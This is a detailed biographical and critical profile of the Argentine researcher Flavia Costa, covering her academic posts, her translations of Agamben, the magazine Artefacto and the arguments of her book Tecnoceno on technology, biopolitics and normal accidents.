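# Flavia Costa: her career, her books and her public views on technology and artificial intelligence

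## Who is Flavia Costa, and what posts does she hold?

Flavia Costa is an Argentine researcher and essayist who studies how technology shapes life, politics and art. She is a researcher at CONICET, the national research council, and an associate professor at the Universidad de Buenos Aires (UBA). She is best known for the word Technocene (*Tecnoceno* in Spanish), the title of her 2021 book. She adopted the word from other authors and uses it for the era in which high-risk, highly complex technologies leave lasting marks on the planet and on future generations.

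Her latest book, *Vidas artificiales* (2026), subtitled "from the pandemic accident to the wars of AI", has made her a frequent commentator on artificial intelligence in the Argentine press. In August 2026 the magazine Revista Anfibia published an extract, *La superinteligencia y la nube de humo* (2026), about the dispute over superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Some experts want to ban its development, while others think the idea is a self-interested exaggeration. Two months later the Buenos Aires daily La Nación published a long Sunday interview with her by Fernández Irusta (2026), *No estamos en un abismo; estamos en un camino con peligros* ("We are not in an abyss; we are on a road with dangers").

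Academic journals elsewhere in Latin America have published interviews with her. *La historia del humano technités y la historia natural, biológica, cósmica* (Osorio, Aulestia Calero and Carrera, 2022) appeared in a journal of the Universidad Central del Ecuador, and a longer conversation, *¿Cómo hacemos de las ruinas el hogar?* (Costa and Santorcuato, 2024), came out in Chile. In the longer one, she explained what she thinks she adds to the debate on the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch defined by human impact on the Earth. That debate usually focuses on climate, fossil fuels and inequality. She wants it to include information and communication technologies, among them artificial intelligence, because planetary logistics, finance and transport all run on such technologies.

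### Training

CONICET dates her first degree, in communication sciences at UBA, to 1989–1997, and her doctorate in social sciences, also at UBA, to 2002–2011. She told Osorio and colleagues that she entered the Faculty of Social Sciences in 1990 and that her thesis dates from 2010. These one-year differences matter little, because UBA students take a common first cycle before they enter a faculty, and a doctorate is often dated later than the thesis. She also studied art history for some years, until she took up teaching instead in 1995.

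Héctor "Toto" Schmucler directed Costa's doctoral research. He had studied semiology under Roland Barthes in Paris in the 1960s, founded the review *Los Libros*, and lived in exile in Mexico from 1976 to 1986. According to Costa, he came home with an unusual view of his field. Most of his colleagues studied communication as a part of culture, but Schmucler saw the relation between the two as one aspect of a larger relation between culture and *técnica*, a Spanish word that covers both technology and technique. He drew on Antonio Gramsci, the Frankfurt School, and Martin Heidegger's essay on technology, which few people in communication studies were reading at the time. Costa and her colleagues kept the word *técnica* because they wanted to think about a general phenomenon or system rather than about individual devices.

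Costa became a full-time researcher only in the early 2010s. In the same interview, she said that academic life in 1990s Argentina could be a vocation but not a way to earn a living, and she worked as a cultural journalist. She described the move into research as not altogether natural, since research has its own rules and leaves less room for the wider culture that had formed her.

### Two institutions

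Costa has two jobs, which short descriptions of her often merge. Her research post is with CONICET (Consejo Nacional de Investigaciones Científicas y Técnicas), a public body that pays scientists and scholars a salary and places them in universities and institutes. She is an adjunct researcher, the second-lowest of CONICET's five research grades (assistant, adjunct, independent, principal and superior). A CONICET adjunct has a permanent research post and plans her own projects, unlike an adjunct at an American university, who is usually a part-time teacher on a short contract.

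She holds that post at the Escuela Interdisciplinaria de Altos Estudios Sociales (IDAES), a school of the Universidad Nacional de San Martín (UNSAM), just outside the city of Buenos Aires, and her teaching post is at UBA. CONICET describes her research topic at IDAES as the theoretical, political and epistemological challenge of AI for the social sciences, together with regulation and the risks to "democratic quality". She held the same two ranks in the late 2010s, according to UBA's *Curriculum vitae*, a short profile for the faculty's website. Some profiles still online describe her as a doctoral candidate, but she has not been one since 2011.

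La Voz's *La era del tecnoceno* calls Flavia Costa a philosopher, while Los Andes' *El desarrollo de la IA aplicado a la guerra es peligrosísimo* (November 2026) calls her a sociologist. CONICET classifies her under theories and practices of communication and information, within a broader division that also includes sociology and demography, so "sociologist" fits only loosely. "Philosopher" describes much of what she reads and writes, but neither of her degrees is in philosophy. Costa places *Tecnoceno* at the intersection of the philosophy of technology, social studies of science, media studies and social theory.

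### The seminar at UBA

Schmucler pressed for the course Costa teaches when he helped to set up UBA's communication degree after his exile. He believed that *técnica* was the great philosophical and cultural problem of the present. He named the course Informática y Sociedad ("Computing and Society") and was its first professor. Patricia Terrero had succeeded him by the time Costa joined as a student assistant, in about 1994. When Terrero died in 1997, the essayist Christian Ferrer took over. Costa calls him a key figure in her generation's formation.

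The seminar is now called Técnica, cultura y sociedad. Profiles that link her to Informática y Sociedad refer to the same course. UBA's *TecnocenoLab* (2025), a notice for students, lists Ferrer and Pablo Manolo Rodríguez as full professors and Costa as associate professor, the rank below.

Costa says that between 200 and 300 students take the course each term. The staff choose a new problem every year. When the problem was technology and the city, the class read Georg Simmel, Walter Benjamin and Richard Sennett alongside the Uruguayan critic Ángel Rama and the Argentine writers Ezequiel Martínez Estrada and Néstor Perlongher. A year on technology and the body covered the politics of life, competing ideas of what it means to be human, and the debate over cloning. The staff combine European theory with Latin American writing because they want each debate to relate to local conditions.

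Costa has also taught outside the faculty. Revista Anfibia's *Programa Diplomatura en Inteligencia Artificial y Practicas Creativas* (2025), the outline of a ten-week online diploma, lists her as the teacher of the opening module, on the "black box" of digital power. The module consists of two two-hour classes and four hours of tutorials and online work.

### TecnocenoLab and the agenda of 2024

A research group has grown up around the seminar. In 2015 Costa, Ferrer, Rodríguez, Claudia Kozak and Gabriela D'Odorico coordinated the unit behind UBA's *Área de Tecnología, cultura y política* (2015). The plan proposed a permanent home for teaching and research on the cultural, social and political sides of technology. TecnocenoLab, which Costa directs, followed in 2023. Its stated purpose is to produce knowledge for public policy on AI and digital systems.

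In the 2024 conversation with Santorcuato, Costa set out the group's work as eight points. She wanted a common agenda so that Latin American researchers could ask their own questions. Latin America supplies lithium for other countries' energy transition, and outsourced programmers and AI trainers for their software. She thinks something similar happens in theoretical work, where the region provides the cases and conflicts while the thinking comes from the north.

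1. Material infrastructure. The image of a "cloud" hides a mass of physical equipment, which she wants social scientists to map. Submarine internet cables, over which states compete, are an obvious case.
2. Waste and energy. The same equipment consumes power and leaves remains, such as the electronic scrap from devices that wear out by design.
3. Datafication, the conversion of conduct, bodies and feelings into digital data. A sociologist who used to ask people about their habits can now count their clicks, and then has to decide whether the clicks are the person.
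4. Regulation: whom the rules benefit, and whether they have enough force. A country may have a data-protection law and no authority strong enough to apply it to a foreign platform.
5. A "philosophy of the accident", which studies technologies through the failures they can produce. If trading algorithms send a stock market into a sudden fall, outsiders gain an opening to ask how those systems work. The idea owes much to Charles Perrow's "normal accident", the kind that a complex, tightly linked system is bound to produce sooner or later.
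6. Deep mediatisation, a term from semiotics for a world in which machines as well as people generate images and speech. A note to the interview cites the Saint George school in Chile, where pupils used AI to make pornographic pictures of their classmates.
7. Technologies that alter living beings, for which she uses the word *ontotecnopolíticas*. She means combinations of computing and biotechnology that reach down to what a living thing is, as when parents could select or edit the genes of their children.
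8. Art together with thought. Theories from the 1930s to the 1950s may no longer suffice for the city, the individual or the human, and artists offer other images. The performer Stelarc, whose work Costa has studied, treats his own body as something to rebuild with machines.

Some of these points are much further along than others. The 2025 notice divides the lab's research into five strands, which match the points on infrastructure, regulation, datafication, accidents and art. Waste, deep mediatisation and the alteration of living beings have no strand. The practical jobs offered to students between August and December of that year were narrower: an online library; maps of AI rules, AI infrastructure, and institutions and festivals for AI art; and a survey of AI accidents and incidents in Latin America. Julián Mónaco, a colleague of Costa's at both universities, supervised them in weekly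 two-hour meetings. The maps and the survey are sensible places for a small group to begin, since other people can check and use them. The larger questions, such as what datafication does to knowledge, are still plans for research.

### Two traditions

Costa interprets the modern age using two older bodies of thought, one on the "technification" of life and the other on its "politicisation", and nearly everything she has written combines them. She and Mónaco explain this combination in *Tecnopolíticas digitales y gobierno de los públicos en el siglo XXI*, an account of their research at IDAES.

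Costa and Mónaco call the first tradition the humanities' philosophy of technology, a label they borrow from the American philosopher Carl Mitcham. Mitcham contrasted it with an engineers' philosophy of technology, which starts from inside technical practice and tends to explain the rest of the world in technical terms. Writers in the humanities' tradition start from philosophy, literature or religion and ask what technology does to human life. They include Heidegger and the French thinker Jacques Ellul. Costa wrote an entry for a Spanish-language glossary of the field on Ellul's "automatism of technical choice", the idea that once one method is measurably more efficient than the others, people adopt it as a matter of course, and hardly anyone can be said to have chosen it. The tradition goes back to the first decades after the industrial revolution, but Costa and Mónaco concede that it was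 never a school or a discipline. Scholars only later gathered its texts under one name.

The two of them take from it the claim that technology is an ethical and political matter because it enters into a way of living. People leave the distribution of energy and money to machines. They carry implants and learn who they are from readings that only a device can take. At that point, they argue, technology has become part of the form of life rather than a set of tools beside it. Costa calls the result "technological forms of life", a term from the sociologist Scott Lash.

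The second body of thought is biopolitics, Michel Foucault's term for politics that takes the life of bodies and populations as its object. He developed the idea in the mid-1970s. In his account, the older European monarchies cared chiefly about winning and keeping territory, and missed much of what went on among the inhabitants. Under the liberalism of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, governments cared about productivity, so they had to attend to the population's births, illnesses, wealth and movements. In a modern vaccination campaign, for example, the state tries to lower the death rate by vaccinating individual people. Scholars who followed Foucault studied "governmentality", the methods authorities in each period use to try to steer how people behave.

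Costa and Mónaco find this second tradition more coherent than the first, and better suited from the start to present-day problems. Costa told Osorio and colleagues that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Argentina's collapse at the end of that year turned her circle towards political philosophy, and that the biopolitical slant of *Tecnoceno* began there. She has also tried to extend Foucault's scheme, which worked on two scales, the individual body and the population. She adds a smaller scale, of cells, tissues and micro-organisms, and a larger one, of relations among species and with the *mundoambiente*. She takes that word from the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, for the surrounding world as both a physical environment and a world of meaning. Genetics works on the smaller scale and ecology on the larger. Little could be governed at either scale without instruments, so the first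 tradition is relevant here too.

The team's research on advertising and marketing in Argentina draws on both the philosophy of technology and Foucault. Costa and Mónaco looked at newer trades, such as data science and interface design, whose practitioners make their living from the records people leave on their devices. They concluded that these experts address people less as prudent or desiring individuals than as black boxes that receive inputs and produce outputs. A philosopher of technology would notice the devices that make this view possible, and a reader of Foucault would ask who uses it to steer whom.

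## What did she do as editor, translator and writer before Tecnoceno?

Most of Costa's work before *Tecnoceno* was collaborative. Her first joint project was the magazine *Artefacto. Pensamientos sobre la técnica* ("Artefact: Thoughts on Technology"), which grew out of the seminar at UBA.

### Artefacto and Papeles de trabajo

The seminar's teachers began planning the magazine in late 1995, at Patricia Terrero's flat in Buenos Aires. Costa and Ferrer (2024) recall in *Presentación de Artefacto* that commercial internet had reached Argentina a year earlier, and that every bookshop in the city displayed Nicholas Negroponte's *Being Digital*, whose subtitle gave readers two options, to be digital or not to be. The group wanted to counter what Schmucler called *tecnologismo*, an uncritical enthusiasm for technology that the two founders compare to advertising. Schmucler's essay against it opened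 the first issue.

Nine people formed the editorial group: Daniel Butti, Costa, Claudia Feld, Ferrer, Claudia Kozak, Daniel Mundo, Estela Schindel, Lucila Schonfeld and Terrero. They chose to have no director and no board of eminent names. They put "thoughts" in the subtitle, rather than "philosophy" or "sociology", because they did not want to write within one discipline. The title alludes to the Greek *techné*, which the founders describe as the common source of art and technology. The first issue's broad contents included a dossier on the designer and socialist William Morris and a glossary of the twentieth century by the novelist J. G. Ballard.

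*Artefacto. Pensamiento sobre la Técnica* (Rey, 2024) indexes eight issues from 1996 to 2015, although Costa and Ferrer date the first editorial to 1997. The first five issues came out within about eight years, and the other three followed in 2007, 2012 and 2015.

The magazine's clearest contribution to Argentine debate was publishing foreign texts on technology that were hard to find in Spanish. The first issue included a lecture by Heidegger on traditional and technical language that had never been published in Spanish. According to Costa and Ferrer, it was central to the education of generations of students. Later issues included selections from other major writers on technology. Lewis Mumford, an American historian, described whole societies organised like a machine. Günther Anders wrote about the atomic age, and Gilbert Simondon about how technical objects exist and develop.

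The editors also published Argentine work alongside these texts. They prepared dossiers on the essayists Ezequiel Martínez Estrada and Héctor A. Murena, and several contributors wrote about the military dictatorship of 1976–1983. Schmucler's 1999 essay dealt with the "technical construction" of disappearance, the dictatorship's practice of abducting and killing people in secret. The magazine thus applied European theory of technology to Argentine history. It is hard to say how far it changed the wider debate, since the evidence for its influence comes mainly from its founders.

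Costa wrote and translated for *Artefacto* throughout its run. In the first issue she translated a text by the art historian Jonathan Crary on the history of the observer. In March 1998 she translated "What Is a Camp?" by Giorgio Agamben, whose books she later translated. In 2001 she and Ferrer introduced a group of texts on biotechnology under the title "Carne picada" ("Minced Meat"). Her last piece, in 2015, was about fitness and *buena presencia*, the "good appearance" that Argentine job advertisements used to demand. Some of the subjects of *Tecnoceno* appear in this work many years earlier.

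She also edited *Papeles de trabajo*, the electronic journal of IDAES, her school at UNSAM. An undated profile, *Flavia Costa*, describes her as its editor when she was still a doctoral candidate, so she had the job by 2011 at the latest. She still had it in October 2013, according to a note by the Brazilian institute IHU (2013). She and Mónaco later published their account of the team's research in the journal's special issue for the school's 25th anniversary.

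### Translating Agamben

Giorgio Agamben is an Italian philosopher best known for *Homo sacer*, a series of books on law and the power of states over life. He argues that the state of exception, in which a government suspends the law to protect it, became a normal way of governing in the twentieth century. It reduces citizens, he says, to "bare life", living beings at the state's disposal.

Costa was an early translator of Agamben in Argentina. Her 1998 translation of his work for a magazine appeared three years before the first Argentine edition of his books listed in *Giorgio Agamben. Obra 1964*, a scholarly bibliography by Zavala Hyde (2012). Zavala Hyde credits her with translating six of his books, all for the Buenos Aires publisher Adriana Hidalgo.

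| Spanish title | In English | First edition | Translated with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estado de excepción* | State of Exception | 2004 | Ivana Costa |
| *Profanaciones* | Profanations | 2005 | Edgardo Castro |
| *Lo abierto* | The Open | 2006 | Edgardo Castro |
| *La potencia del pensamiento* | The Power of Thought | 2007 | Edgardo Castro |
| *El Reino y la Gloria* | The Kingdom and the Glory | 2008 | Edgardo Castro and Mercedes Ruvituso |
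| *Signatura rerum* | The Signature of All Things | 2009 | Mercedes Ruvituso |

Costa translated only some of Agamben's books, so UBA's description of her as translating "the work" of Agamben is too broad. Silvio Mattoni translated *Infancia e historia* for the same publisher, and Ruvituso translated *El sacramento del lenguaje* alone. Publishers in Spain commissioned their own translations of four of the six books in the table. For the other two, *La potencia del pensamiento* and *Signatura rerum*, Anagrama in Barcelona used the Argentine translations. Costa has also translated the Italian philosophers Massimo Cacciari and Paolo Virno, according to the biography printed with Costa and Santorcuato's interview.

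Costa translated Agamben's *Estado de excepción* and contributed more to it than translators usually do. The 2005 reprint of the 2004 edition opens with her introduction and a long interview she conducted with him in 2003. In a footnote, she explains why she translated the Italian *nuda vita* ("bare life") as *nuda vida* rather than the literal *vida desnuda*. *Nuda vida* is less usual Spanish, but readers of Agamben already treated it as the standard term.

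In the interview, Costa questioned Agamben as a critic as well as an admirer. Agamben wanted to break the link between violence and law. She asked whether his readers also needed a theory of political institutions, and he replied that the task was to undo institutions rather than to found them. She objected that removing one institution without creating another sounded like permanent revolution, and asked where such a politics could go. He answered that the relation between the possible and the real needed rethinking, but did not offer a programme. The question still concerns her, and her 2024 research agenda includes regulation, which depends on institutions strong enough to enforce it.

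She also asked him about the hope of leaving the biological body behind for a technical one. Agamben said that bodily life is a kind of technique, so old that people have forgotten it. He thought nobody could properly take possession of technology without rethinking the body that politics has made its object.

Costa continued to explain his ideas to other readers. In a 2013 interview with IHU On-Line, she used the deaths of about 300 people, who drowned off the Italian island of Lampedusa while fleeing their own countries, to show what is at stake when an exception has become the rule.

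### Mundoambiente

Costa also took one of her own working terms, *mundoambiente*, from translation. In *Lo abierto*, a book about the border between humans and animals, Agamben had to translate the German word *Umwelt*. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had used it for the world as a particular animal perceives it and acts in it. A tick in a meadow, for example, responds to the smell and warmth of a passing mammal, but the flowers are not part of its world. Spanish translators usually choose *medioambiente* ("environment") or *mundo circundante* ("surrounding world"). Agamben combined the two ideas in the Italian *mondoambiente*, the source of the Spanish term.

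Costa told Santorcuato that she first used the word *mundoambiente* by intuition and only later understood why she had chosen it. An environment in the ordinary sense is people's measurable surroundings, such as air, water or buildings. A *mundoambiente* is also a world of meanings and values. Costa calls it a theatre of operations rather than a stage set, because it makes demands on the people who live in it and shapes how they respond. Her example is cyberspace, which did not exist a few decades ago and where people now shop, teach and amuse themselves. In 2016, NATO decided to treat it as a field of military operations.

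The pressure of unanswered messages, which Costa calls "communication debt", shows what the word adds. An engineer could describe all of a messaging service's cables, servers and code without explaining why a person feels guilty about a message she has not answered, yet that guilt affects her day as surely as the hardware does. Costa thinks this pressure has grown since the pandemic, and she conjectures that the nervous system can take only so much before it starts to work differently. The word mostly restores a sense that *Umwelt* already had in German, but it is useful because the usual Spanish word, *medioambiente*, makes people think of pollution and nature reserves.

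### Technological forms of life

CONICET lists "technological forms of life" as Costa's line of research. The phrase is Scott Lash's, and is the title of a chapter in his *Critique of Information*, which Costa cites in the 2005 Spanish edition. Lash argues that people now make sense of the world through technical systems and can hardly take part in social life without them.

Costa and Mónaco apply the idea more to the body, and their examples change people's lives in different ways. Someone with a pacemaker cannot put it down after use, as she would a hammer. Parents who program their children's genes decide part of a child's constitution before the child can have a view. Machine-read data are less invasive but alter how people know themselves. A man who reads on his watch that he slept badly learns something he could not have found out alone, and may come to trust the watch over his own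 sense of being rested.

These cases support the claim that technology can be part of how someone lives, but they are less helpful as a guide to action. Costa and Mónaco also count automatic decisions about energy and finance, which affect even people who own no device. A rule that suits pacemakers will be of little use for stock exchanges. The term is best used to see what the cases have in common, and the political questions still have to be asked one at a time.

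### Ludion and art made with living bodies

Costa has pursued the same questions through art. She belongs to Ludion, a group whose full name in UBA's profile translates as "Argentine exploratorium of technological poetics/politics". The group studies art that takes its own technology as a subject. Claudia Kozak, another founder of *Artefacto*, directs it, according to the biographical note in Kozak's *Tecnopoeticas Argentinas*. In 2011 the group published *Poéticas tecnológicas, transdisciplina y sociedad*.

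Kozak's (2006) argument in *técnica* helps to explain the double name. She argued that all art involves technique, and that only an idealist theory of art can ignore this, but that critics who write about "technological art" often make the opposite mistake. They focus so closely on the technology that they forget the society and period it belongs to. On this view, a critic of a video installation should ask who makes and controls the equipment, as well as what the artist did with it.

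Costa's main contribution to this field is a 2020 book chapter on what she calls "techno-poetics of the living". In it she brings together artists who work with living bodies. They include Marc Quinn, famous for a cast of his own head in his frozen blood; the Argentine Nicola Costantino, who made soap with fat from her own liposuction; Gabriela Liffschitz, who photographed herself after a mastectomy; Stelarc, who had an ear grown on his forearm; and Spencer Tunick, who photographs crowds of naked people in public places.

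Costa uses the series to introduce biopolitics at each scale on which it now works. Blood or fat taken out of a body is living matter on a scale smaller than the person, and Tunick's crowds look like a population. She and Mónaco add that artists can go along with the dominant uses of technology, break their rules or resist them, so choosing a technique is also a political choice.

The argument is persuasive about what art can make visible. Few people can clearly picture tissue as something separate from a person, and a bar of soap immediately gives them that picture. The argument is weaker as evidence about biopolitics, because Costa chose works that fit her scheme. It is also often unclear whether a work resists the dominant use of technology or celebrates it. Stelarc's ear, for example, could be read as protesting the redesign of bodies or as promoting it.

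### Health and automatic choice

In 2017 Eudeba, UBA's press, published *La salud inalcanzable* ("Unattainable Health"), which Costa edited with Pablo Rodríguez, her colleague in the seminar. The subtitle refers to molecular biopolitics, which works on the scale of genes and cells, and the medicalisation of daily life. Medicalisation is the process by which ordinary troubles, such as shyness or ageing, come to be diagnosed and treated.

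Both appear in the case of a healthy woman whose genetic test shows a raised risk of cancer, and who now has appointments, scans and perhaps an operation to consider. When medicine treats risks as well as diseases, nobody can ever be healthy enough, so health is "unattainable" in the title's sense. The book continues an interest that runs from the biotechnology texts of 2001 to the essay on fitness.

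Costa's glossary entry on Ellul's "automatism of technical choice" covers the more general question of whether anyone chooses technologies at all. Ellul thought people could still object to the more efficient method, but that competitors would use it and leave them behind. He applied the idea even to surgery. In his view, surgeons perform an operation once it becomes possible, and it is misleading to call that a decision.

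Someone has to decide what to measure when judging efficiency. A motorway may be the most efficient way to move cars but a poor way to get children to school. Costa seems to accept this point in her other work. She and Mónaco want to imagine "other possible technical codes", which would make no sense if efficiency alone determined technical choices, and she told Santorcuato that interfering with technology means thinking in terms other than efficiency. She uses Ellul more to describe how technical change feels to the people who undergo it than to state a law they cannot escape.

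The entry appeared in the *Glosario de filosofía de la técnica*, edited by Diego Parente, Agustín Berti and Claudio Celis for the publisher La Cebra. Costa and Mónaco date the book to 2020, but Santorcuato dates it to 2022 in the introduction to his interview. The later date is more likely, because Costa and Mónaco were writing in 2023 and described the glossary as recent.

### A novel

Costa has also written a novel, *Las anfibias* (2008). The library record gives it 166 pages and places it in the fiction series of Adriana Hidalgo, which was publishing her translations of Agamben in the same years. *Funcionar y existir en el mundo*, Tejada Gómez's (2026) review of *Vidas artificiales* for the newspaper Perfil, lists *Las anfibias* among her other works without giving its genre, so a reader could easily mistake it for another essay on technology.

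## What does Tecnoceno argue, and how was it received?

Taurus published *Tecnoceno*, subtitled "algorithms, biohackers and new forms of life", in Buenos Aires in 2021. In about 190 pages, Costa tries to explain how the world arrived at the lockdowns of 2020. She looks for the answer in the high-risk technologies that spread after the Second World War.

### How the book came about

Costa had much of the material before the pandemic. Pugliese (2022), in *El malestar digital en la cultura*, traces the book to research on surveillance technologies that Costa began in 2016. Costa told Osorio and colleagues that two of the three central chapters came from her work between 2017 and 2019 and the third reworks a chapter of her doctoral thesis.

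In April 2020, a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, Revista Anfibia asked Costa to write about it. Vilardo (2022), in *Apuntes para que la próxima tormenta no nos sorprenda*, dates her article, "La pandemia como 'accidente normal'" ("The Pandemic as a 'Normal Accident'"), to 23 April. Lerman (2022), in *Teoría del accidente*, remembers it as one of the first texts to give readers words for the social side of the pandemic. Costa also wrote the introduction and epilogue of *Tecnoceno* during the pandemic.

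Costa told La Voz that the emergency gave the book its urgent tone. More than 90 per cent of the world's people faced some limit on their movements, and over a third were shut in at home. Social scientists of her generation had learned to study small settings, such as how one group uses Twitter, but she thought an event of this size called for stepping back to check whether the general framework still worked.

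The introduction defines the Technocene and the normal accident. The chapter on algorithms covers the data that companies and states collect about people, and the next covers artists and "biohackers" who use genetic and facial identification techniques for other purposes. The last of the three chapters describes "infotechnological" forms of life, a phrase Costa adapted from Scott Lash because human life has been technological since people began to speak. Rodríguez (2022), in *Hacia un salto de escala en la imaginación social*, notes that these chapters follow Foucault's sequence of knowledge, power and the formation of the self. In the epilogue, whose title plays on Freud's *Civilization and Its Discontents*, Costa asks what Argentina and Latin America should do.

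### A borrowed word and a double process

In defining the Technocene, Costa stresses that future generations, human and non-human, will be exposed to its traces for thousands of years. Buried nuclear waste, for example, can still harm someone in the year 5000.

In her essay *Tecnoceno* (2025), which shares the book's title, Costa credits the word to the philosophers Peter Sloterdijk and Jean-Luc Nancy, who each suggested it briefly in 2015. The anthropologist Alf Hornborg used it that year, and the sociologist Hermínio Martins soon afterwards. Sloterdijk had also suggested "Eurocene", because Europeans started the process.

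The argument begins with two tendencies that Costa sees in modern life, its technification and its politicisation. She argues that as politics concerns itself more with biology, technology reaches further into living bodies. She already held this view two years before the book, when Torrano (2019) interviewed her for *We have a time marked by a double process*, whose title refers to the two tendencies.

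Costa uses egg freezing as one example of how technology and neoliberal politics combine. Since 2014, Apple and Facebook have offered female employees the chance to store their eggs, so that a woman can have a child at forty with eggs from her twenties. The technique does not determine when anyone should become a mother. Its purpose comes from the idea of "human capital", which treats a person's abilities as an asset to invest in and leads employers who accept it to see an interrupted career as a loss. Costa concludes that neoliberal politics gives the technique an aim and a language that it would not have had by itself.

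### The rise after 1950

Costa then discusses when the Anthropocene began. The chemist Paul Crutzen and the ecologist Eugene Stoermer, who proposed the concept in 2000, placed its start in the Industrial Revolution. The chemist Will Steffen and his team later plotted 24 indicators from 1750 to 2010. Twelve covered human society, including population, foreign investment and paper production, and twelve covered the Earth, including carbon dioxide emissions, ocean acidity and the loss of tropical forest. Nearly all the curves turn sharply upwards at about 1950. Steffen called this the "Great Acceleration" and considered it by far the most convincing starting date for the Anthropocene. A few curves, including the one for the ozone layer, have since levelled off.

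Geologists found a matching change in recent sediments, which contain concrete, aluminium, plastic and radioactive material from nuclear tests. In May 2019 the Anthropocene Working Group, which advised the international body for dating rock layers, endorsed the new epoch by 29 votes to 4 and placed its start at around 1950.

Costa gets some of the physics wrong. She attributes the radioactive traces to tests of civil nuclear energy, but most of the fallout came from weapons tests. In a conversation intended for Santorcuato's readers, she also said incorrectly that traces of caesium-137 and americium-241 would last hundreds of thousands of years.

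Caesium-137 loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, and americium-241 about every 430. Plutonium-239 is the lasting marker because its half-life is about 24,000 years, though these differences in decay don't change the date.

Costa argues that very intense and risky energy sources made the growth after 1950 possible. That is true of oil, but nuclear power stations supplied almost no electricity in the 1950s. Radioactivity is therefore poor evidence of what drove the period, even though it is good evidence of when it began.

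Costa calls these energies "inhuman powers", meaning forces that people release but that exceed human scale, so that losing control of them could endanger a large part of humanity and other species. Her main example is nuclear energy, and she also cites aviation and petrochemicals. Her interviewer defines the phrase differently in a note, as power that autonomous and algorithmic systems exercise beyond direct human control. In Costa's own answer, the danger comes from the amount of force people have released, whether or not a machine makes any decisions.

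### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea of the normal accident after the partial meltdown of a reactor in Pennsylvania in 1979. "Normal" does not mean frequent: such accidents follow from how a system is built, although nobody can say which failure will come next. Perrow looked for two features:

- Tight coupling: one step follows another so fast that nobody can stop the process once it has begun.
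- Unexpected interactions: parts of the system affect one another outside the sequence that the designers planned.

Chernobyl has both. In April 1986 the operators were running a low-power test with several safety systems switched off. When they tried to shut the reactor down, a flaw in the control rods briefly strengthened the reaction, and the power ran out of control within seconds. Some of the harm fell on people not yet born, whom Perrow called fourth-party victims.

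Costa built the book on the case of Covid-19, which fits less well. The coupling was tight, since infected people could board a plane before they had symptoms, and the virus reached many countries before their governments reacted. Several factors also interacted in unexpected ways. According to Flores Campos's (2023) review of the book, also titled *Tecnoceno*, Costa points to the growth of cities, extreme inequality and the human invasion of wild habitats, which makes it easier for viruses to pass from animals to people.

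Perrow wrote about systems that people design and operate, such as power stations, but Costa applies his idea to the whole Earth, which nobody designed or operates. Pandemics are also much older than high-risk technology. The influenza of 1918 crossed the world by ship and train. Modern technology can explain how fast Covid-19 spread better than it can explain why there was a pandemic at all. The origin of the virus is still in dispute, and a laboratory leak would be a much more typical example of Perrow's idea than an infection caught from an animal.

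Costa's other cases vary as much. Penchansky (2023), in *Tecnoceno. Algoritmos, biohackers y nuevas formas de vida*, lists the 2008 financial crisis and the Amazon fires alongside Chernobyl and the pandemic. Banks in 2008 were tightly coupled through debts that few people understood. But people started many of the Amazon fires deliberately to clear land, so those fires are hardly accidents in Perrow's sense.

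The idea is also hard to reconcile with the end of the book, where Costa says that preventing the next "normal accidents" is the task that cannot wait. If a system is bound to fail, better management can make failures rarer or smaller but cannot rule them out. Perrow concluded that societies should give up some technologies, including nuclear power. Costa allows for that option. She told La Voz that people can also choose to stop doing something, and in the book she wants societies to know enough to decide when to go digital and when not to.

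### Virtualisation shock

Lerman sees the normal accident and the "virtualisation shock" as the two ideas that unify the book. The shock is the sudden move of social life to digital platforms during the lockdowns. Within weeks, people were working, shopping, studying and holding parties through screens, and Argentine courts and public offices moved their files online after years of gradual change.

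Costa is concerned that hardly anyone chose this. When a school taught only by video call, families had to accept the platform's conditions or keep their children out of class. The pandemic thus gave more power to companies that had not caused it. This part of the argument holds even if Covid-19 was not a normal accident, because it depends only on what people did during lockdown.

### Why information technology belongs on the list

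Reactors and chemical plants are obvious high-risk technologies. Costa puts information technology beside them for two reasons.

One is that the rest of the system depends on it. A factory that orders parts only as it needs them, for example, must exchange information with its suppliers almost instantly. In *Cinco propuestas para el Tecnoceno*, Costa (2024) gives the example of the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when the stock market lost about a trillion dollars in nine minutes. She blames an artificial intelligence program that reacted wrongly to an unexpected situation. American regulators described something closer to Perrow's idea: one large automated sale set off reactions among many trading programs, none of which had to malfunction. Prices recovered most of their losses the same day.

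Her other reason is the danger to democracy. Costa points to the disinformation industry and to "emotional runs", in which alarm or anger spreads through a network as panic spreads through a bank's customers. In the book she also describes how platforms steer conduct, which the scholars Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns had called "algorithmic governmentality". In their account, companies collect data, search them for patterns and build profiles. Rodríguez explains that Costa adds later steps, in which a company aims messages at a narrow group, checks who a user is and finally singles out an individual. Unlike prison surveillance, which required prisoners to imagine a guard watching them and control themselves, this method requires only users' reactions, such as clicks.

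These are two different kinds of risk, because a market crash can happen without anyone wanting it, while someone pays for a disinformation campaign and hopes it will work. Perrow's theory helps with the crash but is of little use for the campaign, where it is more useful to ask the older questions of who holds power and who profits.

Costa's claim to originality also varies in strength. In the 2025 essay she calls the Technocene the only perspective that includes information technology. Her statement to Santorcuato that debates on the Anthropocene rarely include information technology is easier to defend.

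### Four scales of biopolitics

Costa writes in the book that the "biopolitical battlefield", a phrase she adapts from a title by the novelist Michel Houellebecq, has expanded. It now includes two scales that she adds to Foucault's body and population, one below the body and one above the nation.

Blood, sperm, stem cells and embryos belong to a scale smaller than the body, and laboratories keep them alive far from the people they came from. Relations among species, with the *mundoambiente* and even with outer space belong to a scale larger than the nation. The nation-state becomes a middle-sized actor between these two scales. Institutions already govern at both, through rules for tissue banks at the smaller scale and treaties on the climate and nuclear material at the larger.

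Covid-19 involved all four scales at once. Laboratories tested swabs for fragments of the virus, police kept individuals at home, ministries tracked infections, and biologists studied how people live alongside wild animals. The pandemic illustrates this scheme much better than it illustrates a normal accident. The scheme also explains why Costa keeps the concept of biopolitics, whereas the philosopher Byung-Chul Han speaks of "psychopolitics", or power over the mind. Vilardo stresses that the biological life of the population remains Costa's central concern, even online.

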